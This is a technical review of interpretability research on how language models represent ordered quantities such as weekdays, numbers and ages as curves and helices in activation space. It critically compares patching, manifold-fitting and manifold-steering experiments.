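They measured the result in logits, the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The measure is the logit of the original correct answer minus the logit of the answer that fits the new day. A negative number means that the model now prefers the new answer. They compared the circular intervention with three others:

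- replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt that names the new day
- replacing only the top five principal components in this way and leaving the rest alone
- replacing the whole activation with the average

In early layers, writing a point on the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation, and usually better than replacing the five components. The second comparison is not quite fair, because the five-component patch leaves the original day in place elsewhere in the activation, while the circular intervention averages it out. The five components themselves should carry at least as much information about the new day, since they contain the plane of the circle.

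They also tried the plane found by clustering dictionary features at layer 8 of Mistral. At that layer, the probe fitted to principal components gave an average logit difference of −2.58, and one fitted in the dictionary plane gave −2.01. The new answer was therefore typically about 13 times as probable as the original one with the first probe and 7 times with the second.

When Engels and colleagues used both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the order reversed. The probe from principal components gave 0.029, which indicates almost no preference for the new day, while the dictionary probe gave −2.32. They suggest that the dictionary may have found a truer, or at least more robust, feature. This is possibly because they fitted the other probe to principal components of layer-8 activations from only 49 similar prompts, so it could rely on details of those prompts, while the dictionary learned from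 over a billion tokens of varied text.

### Sweeping the radius and the angle

If the model reads the day from the angle, moving a point towards or away from the circle's centre should not change the answer. Engels and colleagues tested this at layer 5 of Mistral. They set the point to (r cos θ, r sin θ) for 21 radii from 0 to 2 and 100 angles, and recorded the model's top answer for each of the 2,100 points. The pattern of answers implied that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

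This rules out the model reading the day from a single direction in the plane, because the regions for different answers would then be parallel strips.

But a later layer could produce this result with seven ordinary linear detectors, one for each day, so the result does not require a specifically circular mechanism. Suppose detector k takes the dot product of the point with a direction at angle θₖ. Its score is proportional to r cos(θ − θₖ), so whatever the radius r, the highest score goes to the day whose angle is closest to θ. The detectors therefore divide the plane into the same wedges.

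The sweep also records only the top answer. The straight line between two days that aren't opposite each other passes through the same wedges as the shorter arc, in the same order, so both paths would give the same list of top answers.

### A helix for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, applied the same approach to whole numbers. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all sums a + b with both numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

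To find the shape, they ran GPT-J on the numbers from 0 to 360 and looked for repeating patterns in the residual stream after its first layer. The strongest high-frequency patterns had periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component for the numbers from 0 to 99 was close to a straight line, with a jump at 100. They therefore modelled each activation as a mixture of a line and several circles:

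h_a = C · B(a), where B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

They call this a generalised helix. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the "circle" with period 2 gives only whether the number is odd or even. They chose the period of 100 partly because it was prominent and partly because people write numbers in base 10. B(a) has nine entries, but sin(2πa/2) is zero for every whole number a, so only eight matter. They found the matrix C by reducing the activations to 100 principal components and using linear regression.

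They tested the fit by patching. They ran the model on a different sum, a′ + b, replaced the activation at a′ with the helix point for a, and measured how much the logit of the correct answer to a + b rose. Each score is the average rise over 100 pairs of prompts that the model answers correctly. For comparison, they also patched in the real activation for a, its first nine principal components, the circles without the line, and a polynomial with nine terms. The table gives GPT-J's scores at the best layer for each method.

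| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | Nine components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| remainder of a after division by 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x in x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

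For addition, the helix had 86% of the real activation's effect, compared with 73% for the nine principal components. No nine directions capture more variance than those components, so the helix's higher score suggests that it fits the part of the activation that matters for addition. The polynomial can follow a slow trend from 0 to 99 but not patterns that repeat every two, five or ten numbers. Its low score suggests that addition in GPT-J depends on those patterns.

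On three of the other five tasks, the helix did worse than the principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models may represent numbers with additional structure the helix misses. They are more confident about addition, partly because removing the helix's directions from GPT-J's activations hurt its performance on addition about as much as ablating the whole activation.

They also checked whether the helix was flexible enough to fit anything. When they fitted it to 80% of the numbers and patched in its points for the other 20%, it still worked better than the principal components. When they assigned the numbers to activations in random order, the fitted helix had no relevant effect. This second check tests the formula rather than the model, because a smooth formula with nine terms could hardly fit a hundred numbers in an arbitrary order.

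The results for the held-out numbers are stronger evidence because the regression never used their activations. The formula predicted each one's position, and GPT-J's output was much the same with the predicted points as with the real ones.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, its answer was too low by exactly 10 in 45.7% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 27.9%. These errors are consistent with the model reading the last digit from a circle with period 10, because numbers ten apart occupy the same point on that circle.

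Kantamneni and Tegmark go further and propose that the models add by rotating these circles. They modelled the activation at the last token as a helix for the answer a + b, and at some layers of GPT-J this nine-term fit worked better than 27 principal components. The fit was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. They could not isolate how the models turn the helices for a and b into the helix for their sum. Overwriting values cannot reveal this step because it replaces the inputs to the computation without showing how the computation works.

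### Working points do not make a working curve

Together, the interventions support the third and fourth of the five claims about use. The subspaces affect the output, and points on the fitted curves act much like the values they represent.

The same results could come from a model that treats the curve as a list of separate points and doesn't use the arcs between them. A later layer could have a separate detector for each weekday, which responds to that day's centroid. Writing in Thursday's centroid would then produce answers for Thursday, and would do so equally well if the seven centroids were in a random order or didn't lie on a circle.

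The held-out numbers only partly close this gap. The regression was not fitted to them, but they all appeared many times in the model's training data, and the model could have a separate detector for each. To test the curve itself, researchers have to use points between the values, where they can compare a path along the curve with a straight one.

### Patches that create the effect they measure

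Another objection is that patching a subspace can produce the expected answer through a route that the model does not normally use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed.

A simple example is a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into three hidden values, h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h₂ would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero, so the network copies x through h₃ alone.

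Now run the network on x = 1 and patch from a run on x = 5, but only along the direction that mixes h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The formula for a single direction is

h′ = h + (v · hₛ − v · h)v

The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success, although h₃ still holds the old value. The variation in h₁, which is not used to compute the output, has activated h₂, which is normally inactive.

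Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, and it should complete the sentence with "Mary". Information about which name came first passes between attention heads through the residual stream. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as desired. They ran it on the hidden units of the layer-8 MLP (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and on the residual stream after layer 8. The scores give the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so a score above 100% means the patch reversed the preference on average.

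| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction, minus the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |

Overwriting the value along one direction in the MLP had a substantial effect, although overwriting the whole layer had no effect of the desired kind. Removing the part of the direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero eliminated most of that effect. The matrix maps at least 2,304 of the layer's 3,072 dimensions to zero, so many such directions can exist. A search found an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers.

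The residual stream passed the same checks. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is less prone to the problem because everything the model has computed at a token passes through it, whereas information can go around an MLP.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, the obviously correct direction in the copying network, also fails the proposed check. Patching along only the part of h₃'s direction that affects the output gives 1.8 in the example instead of 5.

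Their calculation uses a vector shorter than 1. The vector gives the full 5 when rescaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, but so does the corresponding part of the illusory direction. Without rescaling, the illusory direction does better than the correct one, giving 2.6. Either way, the check cannot identify the correct direction in this example. The GPT-2 result does not depend on this check alone, because patching the whole MLP layer also failed.

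Wu and colleagues add that the learned MLP direction made GPT-2 output the other name in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift from a single component is still large, because three such components would change the answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proposes a simpler check, which compares the effect of patching a subspace with the effect of patching the whole activation. For small changes, the output changes by about w · Δ, where Δ is the difference between the two activations and w is the gradient of the output. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can exceed the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. By this reasoning, the rest of GPT-2's MLP layer contributed about −55%, which cancelled the learned direction's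 effect. Makelov and colleagues accept this description as equivalent to theirs, but they think it implausible that so many layers would contain real representations that happen to cancel.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the excess to how researchers train the subspace. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained to make the new answer as likely as possible moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When they trained directions to match the effect of replacing the entire input, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

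These findings cast less doubt on the experiments on curves. The character-count subspace, the circular probe and the helix were all fitted to activations, and none was optimized for a large effect on the output. All three interventions also act on the residual stream. The circle and the helix mostly had smaller effects than the whole activation. The exception is the remainder after division by 2, where the helix scored 1.11 and the real activation 0.98, a difference small enough to be noise.

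### Averaging out everything else

Another weakness of the weekday experiment is that Engels and colleagues replaced everything outside the circle with an average, which gave Mistral an activation that no prompt would produce. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite Grant and colleagues (2026), who found that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and switch on hidden pathways.

Engels and colleagues averaged out the rest of the activation because a model may represent the day in several places, and the other copies would conflict with the edited one. Averaging also ensures that, for a given prompt, the edited activations for Tuesday and Thursday differ only in their position on the circle, so any difference between the two answers must come from that position.

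It is less clear how much the circle contributes when the rest of the activation is present. Patching five principal components left the rest unchanged and usually had a smaller effect, which suggests that Mistral also represents the day outside those components. Overwriting the point on the circle without averaging the rest of the activation would measure the circle's influence against those other copies of the day.

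## Fitting a curve and comparing distances along it with distances in the output

Before testing points between the centroids, a researcher has to choose a curve that joins them. Distances along this curve between any two values can then be compared with other distances, such as those between the model's outputs.

### From centroids to a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves for four quantities in Llama 3.1 8B: weekdays, months, letters and ages. Their prompts pose small sums, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, at layer 28 of 32, and proceeded as follows:

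1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
2. Average them by correct answer. The centroid for Friday combines "four days after Monday" with "two days after Wednesday" and so on.
3. Give each centroid a coordinate u. For letters and ages this is the position in the sequence. For weekdays and months it is the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components.
4. Choose the ends. Letters and ages get an open curve, weekdays and months a closed one.
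5. Fit a cubic spline s(u) through the centroids.
6. To measure the distance between two values along the curve, divide the interval between their coordinates into 150 equal parts, find the point on the spline at each division, and add up the straight distances between consecutive points.

A cubic spline joins each pair of neighbouring centroids with a separate piece. In each of the 64 dimensions, a piece is a polynomial a + bu + cu² + du³, with coefficients chosen so that position, slope and second derivative match wherever two pieces meet. On a closed curve this includes the point where the last piece meets the first, while on an open curve the second derivative is zero at both ends.

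The spline passes exactly through every centroid whatever the data look like, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the model. Any error in a centroid becomes a bend in the curve, and some of the averages are small. The weekday task has 49 distinct prompts, or seven for each answer. The letter task has 48, or two for each answer. (With so few prompts, the PCA step cannot discard anything in these two tasks, because 49 points differ in at most 48 dimensions.)

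The researcher also supplies the order of the values and the choice of ends. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same four tasks, treats this as the main limitation of the spline method. It claims only that a smooth approximation to the activations is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists in any model.

### Choosing among candidate shapes

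The choice between an open and a closed curve can itself be tested. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, compare seven shapes on the same activations. Each shape is a formula for how far apart two labels y should be. With labels between 0 and 1 and δ = |yᵢ − yⱼ|, three of the formulas are:

- line: d = δ
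- circle: d = 2 sin(π · min(δ, 1 − δ)), the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1
- clusters: d = 0 if the labels are equal and 1 otherwise

The others are a logarithmic line, a semicircle, a logarithmic semicircle and a circle with discrete steps. For each shape, the method looks for a linear map W from activations to three dimensions that reproduces these distances, by minimising Σ(‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)². It then scores the map on held-out activations by their stress:

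S = Σ(‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

A stress of zero means that the projected points have exactly the hypothesised distances.

Tiblias and colleagues wrote prompts in which three people each do something at a stated time, followed by a cue such as "The oldest is". They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 2 to 70 billion parameters. The activations for dates fitted a circle best, and those for durations fitted a logarithmic line best. When the question was who was born in a given season, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead, although the dates were the same. The logarithmic result may be an artefact, since the durations in the prompts were spaced logarithmically.

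Different shapes often had similar scores. Ten-fold cross-validation, repeated five times, left some ties, so Tiblias and colleagues drew 500 bootstrap samples (random resamplings of the same data) and found a single best shape for each task. But enough resampling will make even a tiny difference statistically significant, so this ranking does not show that the best shape fits much better than the second best.

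They suggest that models may hold several valid geometries at once. A simpler possibility is that one curve fits several shapes, because W can select any projection. A helix, for example, projects to both a circle and a line. A low stress for the circle therefore shows that the activations have a projection close to a circle, but other projections of the same curve may have other shapes. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* gives a reason why such curves might be useful to a model. The more dimensions a curve winds through, the more functions of the value a later layer can read with a linear map, and p + 2 dimensions are enough for every polynomial up to degree p.

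In a control on durations, randomising the labels lowered −log S from 2.2–2.6 to about 0.5, so the method does not find shapes everywhere.

Tiblias and colleagues also intervened on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They added random noise within the subspace defined by W, at the first layer and on the last token of the time expression. Accuracy fell steadily as the noise grew on all three tasks they tried, even when the subspace had only two dimensions. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the subspace affects the output, but the experiment, like ablation, does not test whether the shape matters.

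The paper also reports that models with better-fitting shapes answered more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.51. This correlation appeared only among the three Llama models that scored above chance.

### When similarity gives distance along the manifold

Suppose the curve is right. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* works out when lengths along it correspond to distances between the values themselves, such as days on a calendar. The theory scales every representation to length 1 and makes two assumptions. The first is the continuous one-to-one map from values to directions. The second is that the cosine similarity of two nearby values depends only on the distance d between them, through a smooth function of its square:

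cosine similarity = g(d²), with g′(0) < 0

Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For nearby values, g(d²) is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Adding up many such small steps along a path gives the theorem:

length on the manifold = √(−2g′(0)) × length among the values

Distances along the manifold therefore match distances between values up to a constant factor, even if the similarity between distant values follows no rule. On a circle of radius 1, the similarity is cos θ, which is approximately 1 − θ²/2 for small θ, so g′(0) is −1/2 and the factor is 1.

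The second assumption needs the square of d. If similarity fell in proportion to d itself, as it does on a random walk, halving the step size would make the measured path √2 times longer, and the manifold would have no definite length. The exponential fall-off that Karkada and colleagues found between words in Wikipedia is also linear in d at short distances. A model that copied this fall-off exactly would break the assumption, but one that kept only the slower waves would not.

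To estimate distances along real manifolds, the paper links each point to its nearest neighbours and takes the shortest route through the resulting network. It reports three tests:

- **Dates.** In an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, distances between dates of the year correlated with calendar distance at 0.97.
- **Years.** In GPT-2 small, the years 1900 to 1999 were almost perfectly in order, but recent years were further apart than early ones. On the scale log(2019 − year), chosen because GPT-2 appeared in 2019, the correlation was 0.99.
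- **Colours.** For colour names arranged by hue, the support was weak.

The paper adopted the logarithmic scale for years after the plain one had failed. An open curve always matches one scale perfectly, the distance along the curve itself, so this result describes how GPT-2 spaces years more than it confirms a prediction. The paper acknowledges that choosing scales by hand would be difficult for features such as emotions. The embeddings also matched only after PCA, though the discarded components often had clear structure. A single false shortcut in the network can also cause very large errors.

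### A second curve, fitted to the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances along the activation curve with distances along a second curve, fitted to the model's output probabilities, so they didn't have to choose a scale by hand.

For each prompt, they added up the probabilities of all spellings of each answer and put everything else into an "other" category. They averaged these distributions by correct answer, then took the square root of every probability. Because probabilities sum to 1, the resulting vector has length 1 and lies on a sphere. Straight-line distance between two such vectors, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance:

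d_H(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

The distance between two output distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they share no possible answer. The square roots of each distribution's probabilities give a point on a sphere. A spline fitted directly to these points would leave the sphere between them, where its squared coordinates would not be valid probabilities. The spline was therefore fitted in a flat space that touches the sphere, then mapped back onto the sphere to give the behavior manifold.

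For weekdays, the curve is a loop in calendar order. When the right answer is Friday, the model gives most of the probability to Friday and much of the rest to Thursday and Saturday, so neighbouring days have overlapping distributions.

The last two columns of this table show how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the behavior manifold.

| Quantity | Values | Distinct prompts | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
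|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 24 | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 91 | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, which means that distances along one are proportional to distances along the other.

### Distances along a curve add up

Distances along any two curves that pass through the same values in the same order tend to correlate strongly, because both increase with each value passed. Suppose each weekday's distribution gives 90% to the right day and 5% to each neighbour. Days that are one, two and three apart then have direct Hellinger distances of 0.76, 0.97 and 1. Along the behavior manifold, the distances are at least 0.76, 1.52 and 2.28. The direct distance soon levels off, while the distance along the curve keeps growing roughly in proportion to the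 number of days between them.

Distances along the activation curve and the output curve both grow with the number of steps between two points, even if the sizes of the steps on the two curves are unrelated. For example, one open curve through 91 ages might have equal steps, while another has steps that vary at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the average. Distances between ages along these two curves will typically correlate above 0.99, because the random differences average out over many steps. The correlation would probably be nearly as high if the researcher shuffled the ages and fitted both splines through them in the same wrong order.

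For every task except ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added points on the stretches between centroids. They excluded pairs of points on the same stretch because the distances between them are parts of one arc and would inflate the correlation. But on an open curve, every distance is part of one arc from the first value to the last, so the exclusion cannot remove the problem for letters and ages, which have the highest correlations.

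The 0.999 still rules out a large systematic mismatch, such as one curve stretching the higher ages far more than the other does. A more demanding test would check whether neighbouring ages that are unusually far apart in the activations are also unusually far apart in the output.

Adding up distances also means that a path through dozens of distinct ages should be much longer than the direct distance between its ends. When Oozeer and colleagues moved activations along the spline for ages, the outputs travelled an average Hellinger length of 8.1. They concluded that the spline overshoots, since no two distributions are more than 1 apart, but that limit doesn't apply to the length of a path.

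The straight-line correlations are low partly because they compare direct distances between activations, which level off, with distances along the behavior manifold, which do not. Comparing direct distances in both spaces would be fairer. The correlations still give some information about shape. On a perfect circle, straight-line distance correlates with distance around the circle at about 0.98, so 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months suggest curves that bend well out of a plane. The 0.36 for ages may come from circles with periods such as 10, which Feucht and colleagues found in this model's sums and which would bring 34 and 44 close together.

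### How much the output layer explains

The activations in these experiments are also close to the output. They come from layer 28, with only about three layers remaining, and from the last token, where the model produces its answer. The centroids also group activations by that answer. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to make sure the model had finished computing the concept. By then, much of the activation may just encode the answer the model is about to give, in which case a match with the output is unsurprising.

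The final step of the model makes some of this precise. It takes the dot product of the last activation λ with a vector γ for each token and turns these scores into probabilities with a softmax, so that p(y) is proportional to exp(λ · γ_y). Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe the geometry that results. They measure the difference between two output distributions by their KL divergence, a standard measure from information theory. A small change Δ in λ changes the output by approximately

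KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where H is the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. For small changes, the squared Hellinger distance is a quarter of this. A smooth curve of final activations therefore always produces a smooth curve of outputs, and nearby activations give nearby outputs.

The softmax does not guarantee that the two lengths are proportional. H changes from point to point, and when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, movement in most directions barely changes the output. A straight line between two final activations also does not produce a straight line between their output distributions. At its midpoint, each token's probability is proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities at the two ends, which favours tokens that are plausible at both. Park and colleagues found that Gemma-3-4B favoured words such as "the" and "called" between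 a context that predicts "Paris" and one that predicts "Berlin".

Park and colleagues experimented on two real models, Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2, but only at the softmax layer. They leave earlier layers to future research. Wurgaft and colleagues call this work the closest to their own and, despite these experiments, describe it as a study of a toy model.

*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to those layers. If J is the matrix that describes how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final activation, then ½ δᵀJᵀHJδ measures how much a change δ at that layer affects the output. A researcher could use this to predict the length of the output path from the activation curve and the model's weights, without fitting a second curve. Wang and colleagues find that the geometry is furthest from flat in early and middle layers. Repeating the distance comparison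 there would be a harder test, because more of the computation lies between the activations and the output.

Deep Manifold's blog post *Single Token Geometry 04* objects that Wurgaft and colleagues give no mathematical reason for the match and that Hellinger distance is merely convenient. It promotes its own theory of neural networks as the explanation. But the softmax partly explains the match, and the choice of Hellinger distance matters little for the length of a given path, because over small steps it agrees with KL divergence up to a constant factor.

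Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances in a task where the model does not simply output the value. They placed unrelated words on a 5 × 5 grid and gave Llama a long random walk across it, so that the likely next words were the neighbours of the current one. They fitted surfaces instead of curves. Distances along the surfaces correlated at 0.99, and straight-line distances at 0.90. On a 9 × 9 cylinder, the figures were 0.99 and 0.81. The model could only have learned these layouts from the prompt, not from how often the words appear together in training text. But the outputs are still words from the grid, and both surfaces use the same grid coordinates.

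The result from their video model, which was trained to predict the movement of a car on a hill, is much weaker evidence. Distances along its two curves correlated at 0.996, compared with 0.06 for straight lines, but both curves describe the same activations. They calculated the "output", a probability for each position of the car, from how close an activation was to the average activation for that position.

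Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that in the weekday, month, letter and age tasks the answers are the concepts themselves, so the outputs show the geometry directly. Their method also covers only the next token and needs a known order to define the coordinates. They don't know whether it would work for concepts such as refusal or sycophancy, which have no such order and affect the output less directly.

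## Moving along the curve or straight across it

If a fitted curve describes how a model represents a quantity, its points between centroids should act as intermediate values. Moving activations gradually from one value to another tests this, whereas overwriting one value with another does not. Wurgaft and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations between centroids along a straight route and a curved one, and recorded the output at every step.

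### Two routes between the same centroids

Let h₀ and h₁ be the centroids for two values, such as Monday and Thursday, and let t run from 0 to 1. Linear steering takes the straight line:

π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

Manifold steering uses the spline s fitted through the centroids, which turns a coordinate u (such as an angle on the weekday loop) into a point in activation space. If the two centroids have coordinates u₀ and u₁, the path is

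π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Linear steering averages the activations, while manifold steering averages the coordinates and then finds the matching point on the curve. Both paths start at h₀ and end at h₁, so any difference in the outputs between those points should come from the route.

Wurgaft and colleagues placed 50 evenly spaced points on each path. At each point they replaced the activation of the last token at layer 28 and let the remaining layers run. They repeated this on 16 random prompts with varying correct answers from the task, and averaged the resulting probabilities. They tested up to 50 pairs of values for each quantity, which covered all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays.

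Along the curve, probability moved steadily from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-neighbouring values, which the paper calls "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the concept was higher than that of any single value. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* has an interactive version of the weekday case, in which the straight path leads the model to predict tokens that are not days.

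Another difference is that linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only its first 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This could give manifold steering an unfair advantage. It makes no difference for weekdays and letters, because those tasks have so few prompts that the 64 components hold all the variation among them. It could matter for months, and more so for ages, which have many more prompts.

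### Scoring a path by its distance from natural outputs

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues used the Bhattacharyya distance between two output distributions p and q:

D(p, q) = −ln Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

The sum is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no possible answer, so D ranges from 0 to infinity. For each of the 50 points on a path, they measured the distance from the model's output to the nearest point on the behavior manifold, the curve fitted to the model's undisturbed outputs. They call the total of these distances the path's energy. A path with low energy produces outputs close to those the model gives on ordinary prompts.

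| Quantity | Energy of manifold steering | Energy of linear steering | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 ± 0.03 | 0.93 ± 0.11 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 ± 0.01 | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 ± 0.07 | 6.95 ± 0.27 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 ± 0.09 | 13.49 ± 0.29 | 2.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant. The ratio is about as large for months and ages as for weekdays and letters, where the two methods replace the same amount of the activation. So the extra 64-component difference probably explains little of the ratio.

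Dividing by 50 gives the average distance per step. For weekdays it is 0.007 along the curve and 0.019 along the straight line, which correspond to overlaps (the sum inside the logarithm) of 0.99 and 0.98. So even linear steering keeps weekday outputs close to natural ones on average, partly because a third of the 42 pairs are neighbouring days, for which the line and the curve nearly coincide. The outputs depart from natural ones mainly in the middle of the longer paths.

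When the steered feature is age, the average overlap is 0.90 along the curve and 0.76 along the line. Manifold steering is clearly better but not perfectly natural. Some of its energy would remain even without steering, because the behavior manifold passes through average output distributions, and the outputs for individual prompts scatter around those averages. Wurgaft and colleagues do not give a score for unsteered prompts, which would show how much.

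Energy does not measure the order or pace of changes in the output. A path whose output stayed at Monday for 25 steps and then switched to a perfectly natural Thursday would have zero energy. The jumps are therefore a separate finding from the high energy, and the evidence for them is a set of plots.

Manifold steering also benefits from passing through every centroid on the way, which has little to do with curvature. Each centroid is an average of real activations for which the model gives a sensible answer. A path from age 36 to age 91 passes through 54 other centroids in 50 steps, so nearly every step is close to one. A model that stored the ages as separate points would also do well on such a path. The weekday paths test the stretches between values better, since a path from Monday to Thursday has about 16 steps in each gap. Scoring the steps between centroids separately from those near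 them would improve the test, but the published energies are totals for whole paths.

### From Monday to Thursday on a circle

Even in the simplest possible representation, a straight path between two points can pass far from the curve. If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart, and Monday and Thursday are 154.3 degrees apart. The straight line from Monday to Thursday is a chord of length 1.95, and its midpoint is only cos(77.1°) = 0.22 from the centre.

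The chord still passes Tuesday and Wednesday in the right order, but faster than the arc does. About 29% of the chord's length is closer to Tuesday or Wednesday than to any other day, compared with 67% of the arc's. With 50 equal steps, that is 14 on the chord and 33 on the arc. The angle changes about 20 times as fast at the middle of the chord as at its ends.

If a model reads only the angle, each point on the chord gives the same output as the point on the arc at the same angle. The output stays at Monday for 36% of the steps along the chord, runs through Tuesday and Wednesday, and stays at Thursday for another 36%. This would look much like a jump in a plot, although the model treats the chord and the arc the same. Apparent jumps are therefore weak evidence that a model depends on the curve.

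The energy results do rule out a pure angle reader, because all of its outputs on the chord would be natural ones and the energy would be zero. So does the probability that goes to tokens other than weekdays. But a model with the seven linear detectors described earlier, one for each day, accounts for both. Suppose day k gets the score

7.68 · r cos(θ − θₖ)

where r and θ are the radius and angle of the activation and θₖ is the angle of the day. All other tokens together get a fixed score of 3.19, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. (We can choose the two numbers to give plausible outputs on the circle.)

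| Position | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday | Not a weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At Monday | 89% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |
| Halfway along the arc | under 1% | 49% | 49% | under 1% | 1% |
| Halfway along the chord | 4% | 12% | 12% | 4% | 65% |

Near the centre, all the day scores shrink towards zero, so the fixed score for everything else is the largest. This model produces unnatural outputs on the straight path and natural ones on the curve, as Llama does, even though it has no mechanism that follows the arc or rotates the circle. Its outputs are natural as long as the activations are far enough from the centre.

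A fairer comparison would add a third route, a straight path pushed out to the radius of the curve. If c is the centre of the curve, R its radius and π(t) the straight path, the new path is

π′(t) = c + R · (π(t) − c) / ‖π(t) − c‖

On a perfect circle, this path follows the arc at an uneven pace, so it would match manifold steering on energy by construction. The curve's advantage would then come from keeping the right distance from the centre. The control becomes informative when the curve bends through more dimensions, as the curve for months appears to, because the two paths then differ. If the rescaled path still did as well as the fitted curve, the radius alone would explain why straight paths fail, while a worse result would mean that the bends matter too.

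Wurgaft and colleagues report no such control. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) uses two related methods, SLERP and Angular Steering, as baselines for another steering method, but does not use them to check a fitted curve. SLERP moves an activation over the surface of a sphere towards a target direction, and Angular Steering rotates it within a plane. SLERP would work well as the control because it keeps the radius fixed and moves at a constant speed.

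### Surfaces and a car on a hill

The grid tasks extend the comparison to quantities with two coordinates. Llama reads a random walk of 2,048 words over a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder, and predicts neighbours of the current word. Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations between pairs of words and averaged over five prompts. They could change the model's vertical position on the grid by steering along the fitted surface, while leaving its horizontal position almost unchanged, and vice versa. Linear steering again produced jumps. The surface for the grid is shaped like half a sphere, so a straight line between two distant words passes underneath it.

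These tasks have an advantage over weekdays because the correct output differs from the value that the researchers wrote in. If they move the activation to a new word's position, the model should predict that word's neighbours. The result suggests that the later layers can still work out the neighbours from a steered position. But the evidence is plots without energy values, and the straight paths have the same problem as the chord of a circle.

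The video model shows the effect in pictures. It predicts the next frame of Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. An encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers, a recurrent network combines them with the driver's action, and a decoder draws the predicted change to the frame. The encodings of the car's positions lie on a curve that almost closes, because the left wall and the goal have similar encodings.

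Wurgaft and colleagues steered the encoding from a position near the bottom of the valley (−0.4) to one near the goal at the top of the hill (0.4) in 20 steps. Along the curve, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. Along the straight line, the car blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, then jumped to the end position.

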